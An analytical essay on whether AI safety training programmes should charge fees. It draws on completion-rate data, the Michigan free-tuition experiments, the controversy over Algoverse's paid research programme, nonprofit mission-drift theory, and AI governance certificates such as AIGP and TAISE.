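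A price works better as a screen for advanced courses than for introductory ones. People applying for advanced training in interpretability already know whether the subject interests them, so an organiser learns more from whether they will pay. According to Jones, BlueDot considered a fee partly to get that kind of information, but newcomers could only have shown what they expected the course to be worth.

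### Why completion rates mislead

On large online platforms, learners who pay for a certificate usually finish far more often than those who study free. Most of this difference could exist even if paying didn't make anyone work harder. People pay because they already intend to finish, because an employer wants to see the certificate, or because they have a settled job that leaves their evenings free. Some platforms also let learners start free and pay later, so some of those who pay have nearly finished the course by then.

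The few figures from programmes in or near AI safety show the same pattern.

| Programme | What participants paid | Started | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | No fee mentioned | 63 | 30 | 48% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | No fee mentioned | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| TARA, 2025 | Refundable A$150 bond | 21 | 19 | 90% |
| Inkhaven, November 2025 | $2,000–4,000, less any aid | 41 | 41 | 100% |

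These programmes differed in more than price, so their completion rates don't show that payment makes people finish. Inkhaven's residents lived together and had to leave if they missed a day, and TARA's participants met in person every Saturday, while AIS Collab Germany ran mostly online groups and accepted almost everyone who applied. AIS Collab Germany's completion rate also rose by 15 percentage points between two cohorts that were both free, so rates can change that much for reasons other than price.

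In winter 2023, 118 people applied to AIS Collab Germany's course and 55 of them never came to a session. A small fee would probably have discouraged many of those 55 from applying, which would have made it easier to form discussion groups of the right size. The organisers estimate that they and the group leaders work 9 to 10 hours for each person who completes the course.

They want to deal with this by setting compulsory exercises, making certificates harder to earn, selecting participants more carefully and being clearer about the workload. Like a fee, an exercise in the application form screens out people who care little, but it takes an evening instead of money. That is harder on applicants with two jobs or small children, but an organiser can at least learn something about applicants from their answers.

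Once someone has paid a non-refundable fee, dropping out costs them nothing more, so the fee can keep them in the course only through a sunk-cost effect. A refundable deposit gives them a new reason to attend each week, because they still have money to get back. For instance, a course supported by the research funder ARIA charged $200 for registration and planned to return $25 for each week attended and $50 on completion. The experiments in Kenya and Zambia aren't evidence against deposits, because their buyers couldn't get any money back.

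An organiser could test whether payment itself helps people finish by copying the Zambian design, charging everyone the same fee and then refunding a random half of them just before the first session. If the two halves finished at the same rate, having paid made no difference. Detecting a rise in completion from 50% to 60% would take about 400 people in each half, which only the largest courses could manage.

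### Free tuition in Michigan

A price can put people off even if they would never have to pay it. The University of Michigan's main campus was the cheapest four-year option for the state's poorest students, but few of them applied. After grants, a student whose family earned less than $30,000 paid about $3,200 a year there, compared with $12,300 at the less selective Eastern Michigan University.

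In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tried telling students the price earlier. In each of two years, the researchers identified about 2,000 students with good grades and low family incomes at about 500 high schools, and picked half of the schools at random. They sent the students at those schools a letter promising four years of free tuition if the university admitted them, with no financial aid forms to complete, and also wrote to their parents and principals.

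Among students who received the promise, 68% applied and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of the others. Enrolled students in both groups received almost identical financial aid, so the promise mostly gave students certainty while they were deciding where to apply.

The Hechinger Report's *Study finds guaranteed free tuition lures low-income students* notes, however, that some low-income families own homes that have risen in value. These families would receive more aid under the guarantee than under the university's usual rules, which count assets, so the guarantee did lower the price for them.

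*The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether telling students that aid existed would have been enough, using 1,796 students at 477 schools. One group received the same guarantee as before. A second group received a letter about the university's existing free-tuition programme, under which families have to prove their income and learn only after admission whether they qualify. The two groups' letters differed by only one paragraph. A third group received ordinary recruitment material.

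| What students received | Applied | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruitment material | 35% | 17% |
| Free tuition with proof of income | 43% | No detectable change |
| Guaranteed free tuition | 63% | 26% |

Of similar students who attend the university, 90% receive grants that cover their tuition, so both offers were worth the same to most of them. But having to ask and wait for an answer removed about 70% of the effect on applications and all the measurable effect on enrolment. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, found that this part of the experiment meets its standards "without reservations" (*The power of certainty*, 2025).

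The students deterred by the uncertainty weren't weak. Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Mobility*, followed up the first experiment and found that the university admitted applicants from both groups at similar rates. It accepted 46% of applicants who had been eligible for the guarantee, compared with 29% of applicants overall.

Students who received the guarantee were also 12 percentage points more likely to earn a degree from a highly selective university. They were 4 points more likely to graduate within four years, though the two groups had the same graduation rate after six years. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but it is the best evidence available on whether people put off by a price would have done well.

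The effect should be smaller for an AI safety course, because someone considering a $300 course has much less at stake than a seventeen-year-old deciding about $66,000 of tuition. On the other hand, nearly everyone in Michigan has heard of its university and knows its degrees are valuable, while a newcomer to AI safety can't be sure of either the price or the benefit of a course, which could make the effect larger.

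### Scholarships that people have to ask for

Most scholarships at fee-charging programmes resemble the less successful Michigan offer. Algoverse gives its scholarships to "exceptional applicants", and nobody can know before applying whether they will qualify. CFAR encourages people to apply even if cost is a barrier and to raise it in their interview, but this still requires them to tell a stranger that they can't afford the workshop.

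CFAR's lower price for people under 25 is closer to the guarantee, because a 22-year-old can read on the website that she will pay $1,900 and doesn't have to explain her finances to anyone. But $1,900 is still a lot of money for many 22-year-olds.

A course could go further and announce that all students, or everyone living in certain countries, can attend free. The researchers in Michigan did something similar, using a list of pupils already eligible for subsidised school meals. Some rich students would get free places they didn't need, but if most students would have received a full scholarship anyway, the course would lose little income and save the time it spends assessing requests.

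### Students, career changers and poorer countries

A fee screens for interest best among people with similar, comfortable incomes. A software engineer earning $150,000 who decides against a $300 course probably isn't very interested, but a student who decides against it may be just as keen as the people who paid. This is one reason to prefer a sliding scale to a single price. If the fee takes about the same share of everyone's income, whether someone pays depends more on their interest and less on their wealth.

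For many career changers, the fee is also small compared with the cost of their time. One participant in BlueDot's free course took a few months off because studying around work and other commitments was too hard. For the engineer, three months without pay would cost $37,500 before tax, or 125 times the $300 fee. Evening sessions would help someone in that position more than a discount would.

A fee in dollars is hardest on applicants from poorer countries. In 2002–03, the average urban household in Zambia had an income of about $250 a month, at the exchange rate Ashraf and colleagues used. A $200 course would have cost about 80% of a month's income, though Zambian incomes have risen since then.

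Selective programmes might not notice these losses, because they would still fill every place. Suppose a bootcamp has 140 applicants for 20 places, about as many as ML4Good gets, and a fee discourages half of them at random. It still has 70 applicants, but on average they include only ten of the 20 people it would have chosen. The other ten places go to applicants who would have ranked between about 21st and 40th, which makes the class somewhat weaker.

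A fee does less damage if it mainly discourages people who aren't serious, and the organiser then has fewer applications to read. The Michigan results are a reason not to count on this, because the students who had been staying away were better qualified than the typical applicant.

### Where participants come from

AIS Collab Germany gives a partial breakdown by city for 234 people who joined the wider AI Safety Collab programme in 2025. London had 32, Paris 15, Berlin 12, Moscow 10 and Bengaluru 9. It also lists three people in Abuja and two each in Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty. The cities it names account for only about half of the participants, so the rest may have been more widely spread.

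Making a course free evidently doesn't draw participants evenly from around the world. The programme recruited mainly through existing local groups, which probably explains much of the imbalance. Advertising the programme in Lagos or Nairobi might bring in more people from poorer countries than any change in price.

Half of CFAR's participants are between 22 and 30, and 10% are over 40. CFAR says that its participants have come from every continent except Antarctica and that most workshops include people from at least three. A price in the thousands of dollars therefore doesn't keep out whole continents, but the people who come from each continent could still be well-off, such as bankers from Singapore.

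Neither organisation reports what its participants earn. CFAR must have some idea, because it sets fees by income. If it published how many people pay each price and how many receive scholarships, outsiders could see whether the sliding scale attracts people with little money or mainly discounts the course for well-off young people.

### Free programmes exclude people too

Defenders of fees can reply that even a free course takes time that some participants could spend earning money. BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, so someone who earns $20 an hour and has to give up paid work to attend loses $600. On the intensive timetable, those 30 hours fall within six days, so many participants would need to take a week's holiday. TARA's participants gave up 14 Saturdays, which is difficult for a parent without childcare or anyone who works in a shop.

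Residential programmes require more of participants. MATS and ARENA pay for travel and accommodation, but applicants may still have an employer who won't hold their job open for three months, an elderly parent to look after, or no guarantee of a visa. A stipend covers part of the cost of attending, but only for those who get in, and there is a lot of competition for free places.

That competition can favour people who were already fortunate. A selection panel reasonably looks for previous research, and applicants who have done some have usually had access to a university laboratory. Kevin Zhu, the founder of Algoverse, says his paid places help to solve this problem. At Berkeley, he saw the few research positions go disproportionately to students from wealthy families, with many from private schools and the San Francisco Bay Area.

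Zhu was describing his own impressions, and he has a financial interest in the conclusion. But his account of how students get research experience is plausible.

His argument is strongest when the alternative to a paid programme is no programme at all, which may be the case if no funder wants to teach machine learning research to thousands of undergraduates. If grants paid for it, a free programme could also reach his students by giving less weight to previous research and more to a test task that anyone with a laptop could attempt.

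Zhu says he is confident that Algoverse has helped a significant number of the least privileged students, but he doesn't know how best to measure its effect across all income levels. A good start would be to record how many students received scholarships, how much of the fee the scholarships covered, and how many accepted applicants declined because of the cost.

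## Do paying students change what is taught?

A fee can change what a course teaches as well as who takes it. People who worry about this usually argue that students pay for training that will benefit them personally, and that organisers who need the money will teach more of what students want to buy. They conclude that the safety content will shrink, because the training students will pay for isn't the training that would reduce the risks of advanced AI.

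Paying students may not change what is taught. Most people buy training for their own benefit, but some of CFAR's customers saw the price as part of doing good. Programmes also differ in how much they need the money. CFAR was funded mainly by grants in 2019, so it could teach things that put some customers off. An organisation that depends on tuition is less free to do that.

The third step assumes that students choose a programme by its content. A high-school student who wants a published paper may not care whether it is about recognising images or catching language models that deceive their users. In that case, the organiser can pick the subject but is under pressure to get students published quickly and reliably.

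Students and funders also want some of the same things. A student who hopes for an engineering job and a funder who hopes for more engineers in safety research both want good programming lessons. They are more likely to disagree about spending an afternoon on how humans could lose control of AI, because few job interviewers will ask about it.

### What economists expect when charities sell things

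Suppose a course with 100 participants spends ten hours on AI risk. If the organiser replaced five of those hours with interview practice, another 50 people would join at $300 each. The course would take in $15,000 more, but it would provide 750 participant-hours on AI risk instead of 1,000.

An organiser who cared only about income would make the change, but so might one who cared about AI safety, if the extra money could pay for a free course that provided more than the 250 lost hours. In James's model of this kind of choice (*How Nonprofits Grow*, 1983), managers carry out some activities only because they are profitable, and use the profit to pay for activities they value. For example, a university might use large undergraduate classes to fund research. On this view, a charity can serve its mission better overall by selling something it cares little about.

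Weisbrod (1998), in *To Profit or Not to Profit*, also treats sales mainly as a way for nonprofits to pay for their missions, but he is more worried that competing for customers may lead a nonprofit to behave like a business. A training organisation could change in this way gradually, as it hires people who are good at selling and starts to judge courses by how fast they fill.

CFAR's plans for 2018 fit the first part of both accounts, because it intended to spend the profits from its paid workshops on free programmes it valued more.

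Studies of mission drift mostly look at whom an organisation serves, which is easier to measure than what it teaches. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) looked for signs that lenders to the poor were moving to richer clients. Average loans had not grown across the industry, although higher profits and costs were associated with larger loans. *Tuition Rich, Mission Poor* (Jaquette, Curs and Posselt, 2016) studied American public research universities, which charge out-of-state students more. Where the share of those students grew, the share from low-income families tended to fall.

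The university study is closer to AI safety training, but it concerns admissions and shows only an association. Neither study tests whether fees change a syllabus. A direct test would compare what a course taught before and after it began charging, but no AI safety programme seems to have published such a comparison.

### What Algoverse sells

Algoverse's AI Research Program is the best-documented example of students paying for research training close to AI safety. Algoverse invites them to "publish your own professional research to top AI conferences" such as NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious in machine learning. Doing well there can lead directly to job offers, according to Fortune (2026).

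Algoverse also says it improves students' chances of getting into top universities and of having careers in technology. Its success stories include a team of four who presented a paper at NeurIPS. Two of them later got into Stanford, and Algoverse notes that one of the others already had a college place and the other lived in Germany. One student wrote in a testimonial that "the focus of the program is gaining an authorship & research paper", though he said that talking to the staff did more for his career.

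Many of the paying students are still in high school. General (2026), in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, writes that Algoverse works primarily with high-school students, whereas Algoverse says it serves college students, high-school students and professionals. Of the 13 students quoted or profiled in Algoverse's description of the programme, eight were in high school or had just left. Algoverse chose those testimonials, so they don't show what proportion of all its students are in high school.

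For high-school students, the private benefit may arrive within months, when a university reads their application. Any career in AI safety is years away.

Algoverse reports that 15 of 22 teams in its autumn 2024 cohort and 14 of 20 in its winter cohort had a paper accepted, or 69% overall. It calls this comparable to the 30–50% that it says established research institutions typically achieve at top conferences. The comparison favors Algoverse because it counts teams, which can try several venues, while a conference's acceptance rate counts submissions. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, 64% of teams would succeed within two attempts and 78% within three.

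Many of the papers Algoverse names appeared at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the main conference. The 2026 LessWrong post *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says that workshops have a lower bar for results and that their papers help a career less than main conference papers do. Being first author also helps more than being a later author, and a team of four normally has only one first author.

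At the 2026 price, 22 teams of three or four students would pay about $219,000 to $293,000 in total, before scholarships. Algoverse therefore depends on students' money, and it offers them a clear private benefit. It is harder to tell whether this has changed the research they do.

### One hundred and thirteen papers

In December 2025, The Guardian reported that Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed authorship of 113 AI papers that year. Landymore writes that 89 of them were due to be presented at NeurIPS that week, and that many had Algoverse students as co-authors. Zhu had recently finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley.

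The story quoted Hany Farid, then a computer science professor at Berkeley, who said he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, let alone help to write them. He called Zhu's papers a "disaster", and said Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. Farid researches digital forensics and image analysis, according to The Cairo Review.

The arithmetic supports part of this. If Zhu had worked 2,000 hours that year, all on research, he would have had less than 18 hours per paper. That is enough time to suggest an idea and comment on a draft, but not to check the code and data closely.

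Zhu's students had more time. At the workload Algoverse expects, a team of three or four would put in between 180 and 480 hours over the 12 weeks. One full-time researcher would work about 480 hours in the same period. Each team also has a dedicated mentor. So a paper could contain a fair amount of work even if Zhu did little of it, though the quality of that work depends heavily on how closely the mentor checked it.

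Farid also said he was "fairly convinced" that the whole operation was "vibe coding", meaning letting AI tools write the software with little checking. This is a suspicion, and neither Landymore nor General mentions a systematic review of the papers. Zhu would not confirm or deny to The Guardian that AI had written the papers. He said his teams used standard tools such as spellcheck and reference managers, and sometimes language models for copy-editing or improving clarity.

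The papers cover a wide range of subjects. *General* lists locating nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa, evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects, and reports researchers' view that each normally needs specialised knowledge and repeated testing. An organisation whose main purpose was AI safety would probably have chosen a narrower range. Students' interests would explain the breadth if they shaped the projects, but it could equally come from mentors with different backgrounds.

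### The argument on LessWrong

A few months later, Zhu answered some of his critics in the comments on the *Roadmap*, which listed Algoverse's free safety fellowship among programmes worth considering. A reader who had looked into Algoverse called it "basically a pay-to-play program", in which about $3,000 bought a roughly 70% chance of publishing at a NeurIPS workshop. The reader thought it looked like the college admissions industry moving into research credentials.

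Zhu replied that reviewers had judged Algoverse's papers by the same standard as everyone else's. He wrote that he didn't control that standard and would be happy to see conferences and workshops raise it.

This reasonably answers the suggestion that money buys acceptance, since students pay Algoverse and nobody has shown that conferences treat its papers more leniently. It is a weaker defence of the papers' quality, because reviewers were overstretched. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2020, and used PhD students to help review them.

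Fortune reports that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found hundreds of citations that AI tools had invented. These citations appeared in at least 53 papers, about 1.3% of the total, although at least three reviewers had read each submission. A paper can therefore pass review with errors that checking the references would have caught. The finding covers the whole conference and is no reason to think Algoverse's papers were worse than average.

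Zhu also called Algoverse's papers a "rounding error" in the growth of the field. The reader counted the papers at one 2025 NeurIPS workshop and found Zhu's name on 10 of 223, or 4.5%. Both descriptions can be fair, because a few dozen papers are a tiny share of NeurIPS as a whole but can be a noticeable share of a small workshop. His 89 papers equal about 0.4% of the conference's submissions, though this is only a rough guide because that total may not include workshop papers.

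The reader then asked whether it was awkward to agree that weak standards were a problem "while turning it into a business". Zhu may sincerely want higher standards, but they would hurt his business. If they cut the share of successful teams from 69% to 30%, most customers would finish without the accepted paper that Algoverse advertises.

Zhu also defended the fee as a fraction of what programmes such as Veritas AI charge. *Veritas AI 2026 Programmes Fees*, a page from Immerse Education, a competitor, lists Veritas prices from $2,290 to $7,900. Algoverse's $3,325 is 42% of the highest price but 45% more than the lowest, so the claim holds only against the more expensive options. Veritas also offers aid of up to the full fee.

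Zhu thought The Guardian's story was misleading in several ways and offered to explain further. The reader asked him to, but the thread contains no answer.

### Can an organiser steer paying students?

Zhu wrote that a large fraction of the paid programme's research is related to AI safety. Many students arrive with a general interest in AI, and Algoverse can often direct them towards interpretability or evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) instead of work that only makes systems more capable.

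If he is right, tuition has brought people into safety research who weren't looking for it. This is plausible because a student who mainly wants a publication has little reason to refuse a safety topic. It also means an organiser with a mission may have the most freedom to choose topics when paying students have no strong preference.

Zhu gave no count, however, and the four papers featured in Algoverse's longer student stories don't obviously support him. Two are about skin-tone bias in medical AI, one is about speeding up image recognition, and one is about improving language models' reasoning. Bias is a safety concern on a broad definition, but none of the four is about interpretability or losing control of AI. Algoverse presumably chose these stories to appeal to applicants, so the papers may not be typical of its research.

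Most of the papers are public, so someone could settle the question by sorting Zhu's 113 titles by subject. They would learn more by doing the same for several years of papers and asking students what they had wanted to study when they applied.

Even a good result might not be useful, because a team with 12 weeks and a conference deadline has reason to choose a small experiment that will produce a clear outcome. Some safety questions suit that format, such as whether a known test works on a new model. Others need months of work that may not produce a result, and it is hard to persuade a student who has paid for help with publishing to take those on.

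### How much of this does tuition explain?

Algoverse charges students, promotes publication and university admission, and produced an unusual number of papers under its founder's name, all of which is well documented. The claim that tuition affects what it teaches is inferred from its incentives, since there is no documented case of Algoverse dropping a topic or lowering its standards because paying students wanted it to.

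The inference is stronger for the number of papers than for their subjects. Each extra team brings in about $10,000 to $13,300 at the full price, so Algoverse can keep adding teams while students keep enrolling, whereas a grant usually pays for a fixed number of places. A paying student who finishes without submitting a paper is also likely to be disappointed, which creates pressure to submit even when the results are weak. At least one fellowship that pays its fellows asks every team for an online post but asks for a paper only if the research supports one, a rule that a programme selling publication would find hard to adopt.

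Zhu's own total has other explanations. According to the reader on LessWrong, Algoverse's rules make it optional for teams to list him as an author, so the total depends on how often they do. A free programme with as many teams that listed him as often would produce a similar number. Zhu also has a personal reason to publish, as many academics do, though his papers help the business too. He promotes his "100+ top conference papers in the past year" on LinkedIn.

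Algoverse has run AI research programmes since 2023 and added its safety fellowship in the winter of 2025–26, so its range has moved towards safety, not away from it, while it has charged tuition. General calls it a company. If its purpose was to sell research experience from the start, James's and Weisbrod's theories about nonprofits don't apply to it directly. Its record is better evidence of what students will pay for than of how a fee would affect an organisation like BlueDot.

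### The free fellowship beside it

Algoverse's free AI Safety Fellowship is part-time and online. The *Roadmap* says Coefficient Giving funds it, while Zhu said only that philanthropic organisations do. The critical reader searched for a public record of Coefficient Giving's support, including on the funder's own website, and found none. The lack of a record is weak evidence of anything, but it means outsiders can't see what the funder asked for or how it will judge the results.

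The author had included the fellowship because it was free, and admitted that the paid programme gave him "off feelings" too. The reader wondered whether that was a reason to distrust the whole provider.

Separate funding does help protect the fellowship's content, because its students can't threaten to take their fees elsewhere. Algoverse can therefore require everyone to work on safety and turn down applicants who only want a line on their CV. The funder can also withdraw if the research moves away from safety.

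But both programmes depend on Zhu's time and Algoverse's reputation, and probably on some of the same staff. Of the nine people on Algoverse's team page, three have backgrounds in AI safety or AI risk. Callum McDougall works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, Shi Feng leads a university group that studies loss of control, and Sunishchal Dev, a former MATS scholar, works on biological threats from AI at the research organisation RAND. If one of them has time for only one more team, Algoverse must decide whether to give that time to a paying team.

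Money can also move between the paid programme and the fellowship. If the fellowship's grant pays for software or a manager that both programmes use, the paid programme becomes more profitable, even though the grant's stated purpose is safety training. Tuition could also cover fellowship costs that the grant leaves out. That would be the kind of cross-subsidy James describes, but Zhu hasn't said that tuition supports the fellowship.

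Separate accounts would show whether this happens. Algoverse could also publish each programme's topics and acceptance results. If the fellowship's teams took on harder questions and sometimes finished without a paper, that would be good evidence that the separation works.

Algoverse's paid programme can also affect who gets into free ones. The *Roadmap* advises aspiring researchers to build a publication record by starting with easier programmes and moving up to more selective ones. Its author estimates, from anecdotes, that the typical person accepted by a full-time safety fellowship that pays its fellows already has a first-author paper at a top conference's main venue, or something equivalent. A workshop paper from Algoverse falls short of that, but it may help someone get into one of the easier fellowships. Students who can pay for Algoverse would then have a small advantage when applying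 to free programmes.

### Funders have preferences too

Free programmes therefore create some of the demand for credentials that Algoverse serves. The *Roadmap* says the main goal of the unpaid fellowships in the middle of its sequence is a first strong research result, preferably a publication at a top conference. Anthropic, which pays its fellows, advertises that more than 65% of them have published work from the programme. Algoverse's figure of 69% is close, but it is the share of teams with accepted papers, whereas Anthropic's is the share of fellows with published work of any kind.

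Sydney AI Safety, which runs a ten-week fellowship, tells applicants that other programmes in the field are "primarily designed to accelerate your career as fast as possible". It promises that its own priority will be equipping people to make a difference. It is advertising against those programmes, so its description isn't neutral. But nearly all of those programmes are free, so if the description is even partly right, courses can shift towards students' private benefit without charging them.

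A grantmaker can't observe how much a course has reduced the risk from AI, so it looks at how many participants published or found jobs in the field. Organisers then have good reason to teach what improves those figures. They may also neglect people whose success is harder to show, such as someone who would make a good operations manager but not a researcher.

Some funders influence the work more directly than any student could. Anthropic's fellows, more than 200 since early 2025, investigate "some of Anthropic's highest priority AI safety research questions". OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship with its own list of priority areas, including robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. These subjects are important, and applicants know who is paying, but a fellow who wanted to study whether the company funding them should stop training larger models would probably need another sponsor.

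Coefficient Giving funds MATS and also takes part in its training. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers with the funder's technical safety team. They help investigate grants and plan new organisations, and their tasks depend partly on what the team needs. This could be excellent training for a job that few people know how to do. But it also lets a funder teach some of the field's future grantmakers how to judge projects, and they will probably adopt some of its assumptions.

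Donors can also affect how an organisation treats its students. Salamon says that the search for safety recruits at CFAR made her less attentive to other participants.

A programme can refuse one of many paying students more easily than it can refuse its only donor. If 100 students pay $3,000 each, refusing an unreasonable request from one of them costs the programme $3,000. If a single foundation gives the whole $300,000, the programme may lose all its funding by refusing. But the students may all want the same thing, such as a publication before university applications are due, and the programme can't afford to refuse them all.

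Students can tell whether the explanations were clear and the mentor turned up, which a funder usually learns second-hand. They are poorly placed to judge whether a research topic matters for AI safety, especially before the course. A specialist grantmaker can judge that better, and unlike most customers, it pays because it wants the risk to fall. Its influence is therefore less likely than students' to distort the content of an introductory course or a safety research programme. Students' judgement is more useful for a class in programming or scientific writing, so charging them does less harm there.

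A grantmaker's mistakes can spread further, though. If Algoverse's customers prefer easy papers, this mostly harms Algoverse's research and the workshops that review it. Coefficient Giving supports both BlueDot and MATS, so if it overrates a line of research, newcomers may encounter the same mistake in their first course and again in their fellowship.

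## Will employers and AI companies pay for training?

An employer who pays for a course can lose the benefit when the employee resigns. In 1964, the economist Gary Becker built a theory of training around this risk. He distinguished *specific* training, which is useful only at the firm that provides it, from *general* training, which is also useful at other firms. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) summarises Becker's conclusion that firms in a competitive labour market will pay for specific but not general training.

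Suppose a course makes an engineer worth an extra $10,000 a year to any technology company. If the market is perfectly competitive, other companies will offer her $10,000 more, and her employer has to match them or lose her. Either way, she receives the whole benefit of the course and her employer receives none, so Becker would expect her to bear the cost.

Yet employers do buy general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, survey theories that explain this by imperfections in the labour market. The same economists, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, argue that these imperfections can compress wages, so that a worker's pay rises by less than her output when she learns something. That gives the employer a return:

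*employer's gain = (g − w) × T − C*

Here *g* is the rise in the worker's yearly output, *w* the rise in her yearly pay, *T* the number of years she stays and *C* the cost of the course. If other companies would pay the engineer only $6,000 more, her employer keeps $4,000 of her extra output each year, and a $2,000 course pays for itself in six months. The employer gains only if training widens the gap between what she produces and what she is paid. A company that pays everyone $4,000 less than they produce, trained or not, gains nothing by training them.

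Wages can be compressed because changing jobs is slow, or because other employers can't easily see what someone has learned. Kessler and Lülfesmann add that employers have more reason to fund general training if they can also offer specific training. If the engineer learns both how to test language models and how her company's model behaves, part of her knowledge is worth nothing elsewhere, so she and the company both gain if she stays.

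Many AI safety courses are meant to help participants change jobs. If the engineer leaves for a safety charity, *T* falls to zero, and her employer has paid for training that helped her leave. So most employers will prefer training for the jobs their staff already have. The obvious exception is an employer that expects to hire the graduates.

### Certificates for people already in the job

IAPP, a professional body best known for certifying privacy specialists, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) exam. In 2025, a first attempt cost $649 for members and $799 for non-members. Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*, a guide for candidates, lists the same $799 price for 2026 and suggests budgeting another $200 to $1,200 for training.

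The *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* costs $795, including the course. The Cloud Security Alliance, which sets security standards for cloud computing, developed it with Northeastern University. Commercial trainers offer classes for both exams. Global Knowledge's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) + Exam* lasts two days, and Learning Tree's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification* lasts three.

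| What the buyer gets | Price | Cost of failing once |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP exam only | $649 members, $799 others | $475 members, $625 others |
| Two-day AIGP class with exam, September 2026 | €2,595 before VAT | Not stated |
| TAISE self-paced course with exam | $795 | Nothing, as the price includes a second attempt |

AIGP holders also have continuing costs. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists a two-year maintenance fee of $250 for nonmembers, and Open Exam Prep says holders need 20 credits of further education in the same period. A training organisation can therefore earn from the same person more than once, unlike with an introductory course that people take only once.

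None of these sellers says how many of its buyers are employers, but they clearly expect some. The Cloud Security Alliance advertises team training, and Global Knowledge will teach its class at a company's offices. IAPP gave groups of five or more €150 off each place at its European conference in June 2026.

Training budgets limit what employers will buy. TÜV Rheinland's *Hoher Bedarf an KI-Kompetenzen* (2026) describes a survey of 500 decision-makers at German companies, in which 65% of employers allowed at most €1,000 per employee a year for all training. The TAISE course fits within that budget, but the two-day AIGP class would use more than two and a half years of it.

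Even so, some companies presumably pay the higher price, which is high for AI safety training. TARA's 14 Saturdays of technical training cost A$899 per participant. A place on the AIGP class costs almost three times as much, even before converting from a currency worth more than the Australian dollar. A nonprofit that could sell such places could use the money left after teaching costs to help fund its other work.

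If Acemoglu and Pischke are right, it is odd for an employer to pay for a certificate, because it shows rival employers what the holder has learned and makes it easier for the holder to leave. Holders of the TAISE certificate, for example, get a digital badge to show on LinkedIn. An employer that pays for a certificate must want something besides the training itself, such as evidence for customers and regulators that somebody qualified is in charge. A certificate from an established body provides this, but one from a little-known AI safety charity might not, even if its course were better.

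### What the certificates teach

BlueDot Impact's free *Technical AI Safety* course is a useful comparison for TAISE because both introduce their subject to working professionals. The table lists TAISE's ten modules, then the BlueDot topics not named in any of them.

| Topic | TAISE | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works, generative models and their uses | Modules 1–3 | Assumes basic knowledge; separate two-hour course |
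| Ethics, transparency and explainability | Module 4 | Partly, through interpretability |
| A model's life cycle and the threats to it | Module 5 | Partly, through evaluations and red-teaming |
| Governance, risk management and compliance | Module 6 | Not listed |
| Introduction to AI security and safety | Module 7 | Safety is the whole course |
| Cloud security | Module 8 | Not listed |
| Data security and privacy | Module 9 | Not listed |
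| Continuous learning and adaptation | Module 10 | Not listed |
| Alignment, including training on human feedback | Not listed | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Not listed | Yes |
| AI control: using a system safely even if it tries to cause harm | Not listed | Yes |
| Scalable oversight: checking work too hard for people to judge unaided | Not listed | Yes |

The exam gives little weight to AI security and safety. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, six on each module, and the pass mark is 80%. A candidate who got all six questions on AI security and safety wrong could still score 90% and become a Trusted AI Safety Expert. Module titles leave out a lot, so Module 7 may well mention alignment.

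The Cloud Security Alliance is also inconsistent about how advanced the certificate is. It credits holders with "advanced knowledge and applied skills" on the badge website Credly, but lists the certificate's level there as "Foundational".

The AIGP also deals mainly with problems organisations face when they build or use AI. The possible answers to one practice question in IAPP's study guide include data quality, historical training data and data drift, which happens when the data a model receives in use stop resembling its training data. BlueDot also has an AI governance course, which probably has more in common with the AIGP than its technical course does.

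The certificates can reasonably leave out AI control. A bank that uses a chatbot needs to know whether it leaks customers' data, and very few of the bank's staff will ever have to contain a model that is working against them. To sell to that bank, an AI safety nonprofit would have to teach mostly privacy, compliance and security, where established trainers already have the teachers and the reputation, and its own speciality might fill one module.

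Such a nonprofit could try to sell only that module, perhaps as a one-day class on testing models for dangerous behaviour. That would keep the teaching close to the nonprofit's purpose, but the customers would be the few companies that build or test advanced models, or expect to.

### Does the EU's AI literacy duty create customers?

A legal duty could lead employers to buy training they otherwise wouldn't. The EU's AI Act imposes one across the whole economy, and according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), no other jurisdiction has anything like it. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has applied to *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. At first, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

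That duty is now weaker. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission wanted to drop the obligation on companies and only have governments encourage them. In March 2026 the European Parliament insisted on keeping a milder version, and the final text follows Parliament's wording almost exactly. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff.

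The new text adds that companies needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible, says in *AI literacy* that the law doesn't require certificates, outside trainers or a standard course. But it recommends that companies keep records of what they have done, and warns that failing to train staff could count as a breach of the duty of care if something goes wrong. It also directs readers to a wide range of free courses.

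So a company can comply without buying anything, though training sellers have sometimes suggested otherwise. Slides from December 2025 by Fraunhofer IAIS (2025), a German research institute that sells courses on the AI Act, had a heading that translates as "Duty to provide AI training since February 2025". But Article 4 has always called for "measures", and a course is only one of them.

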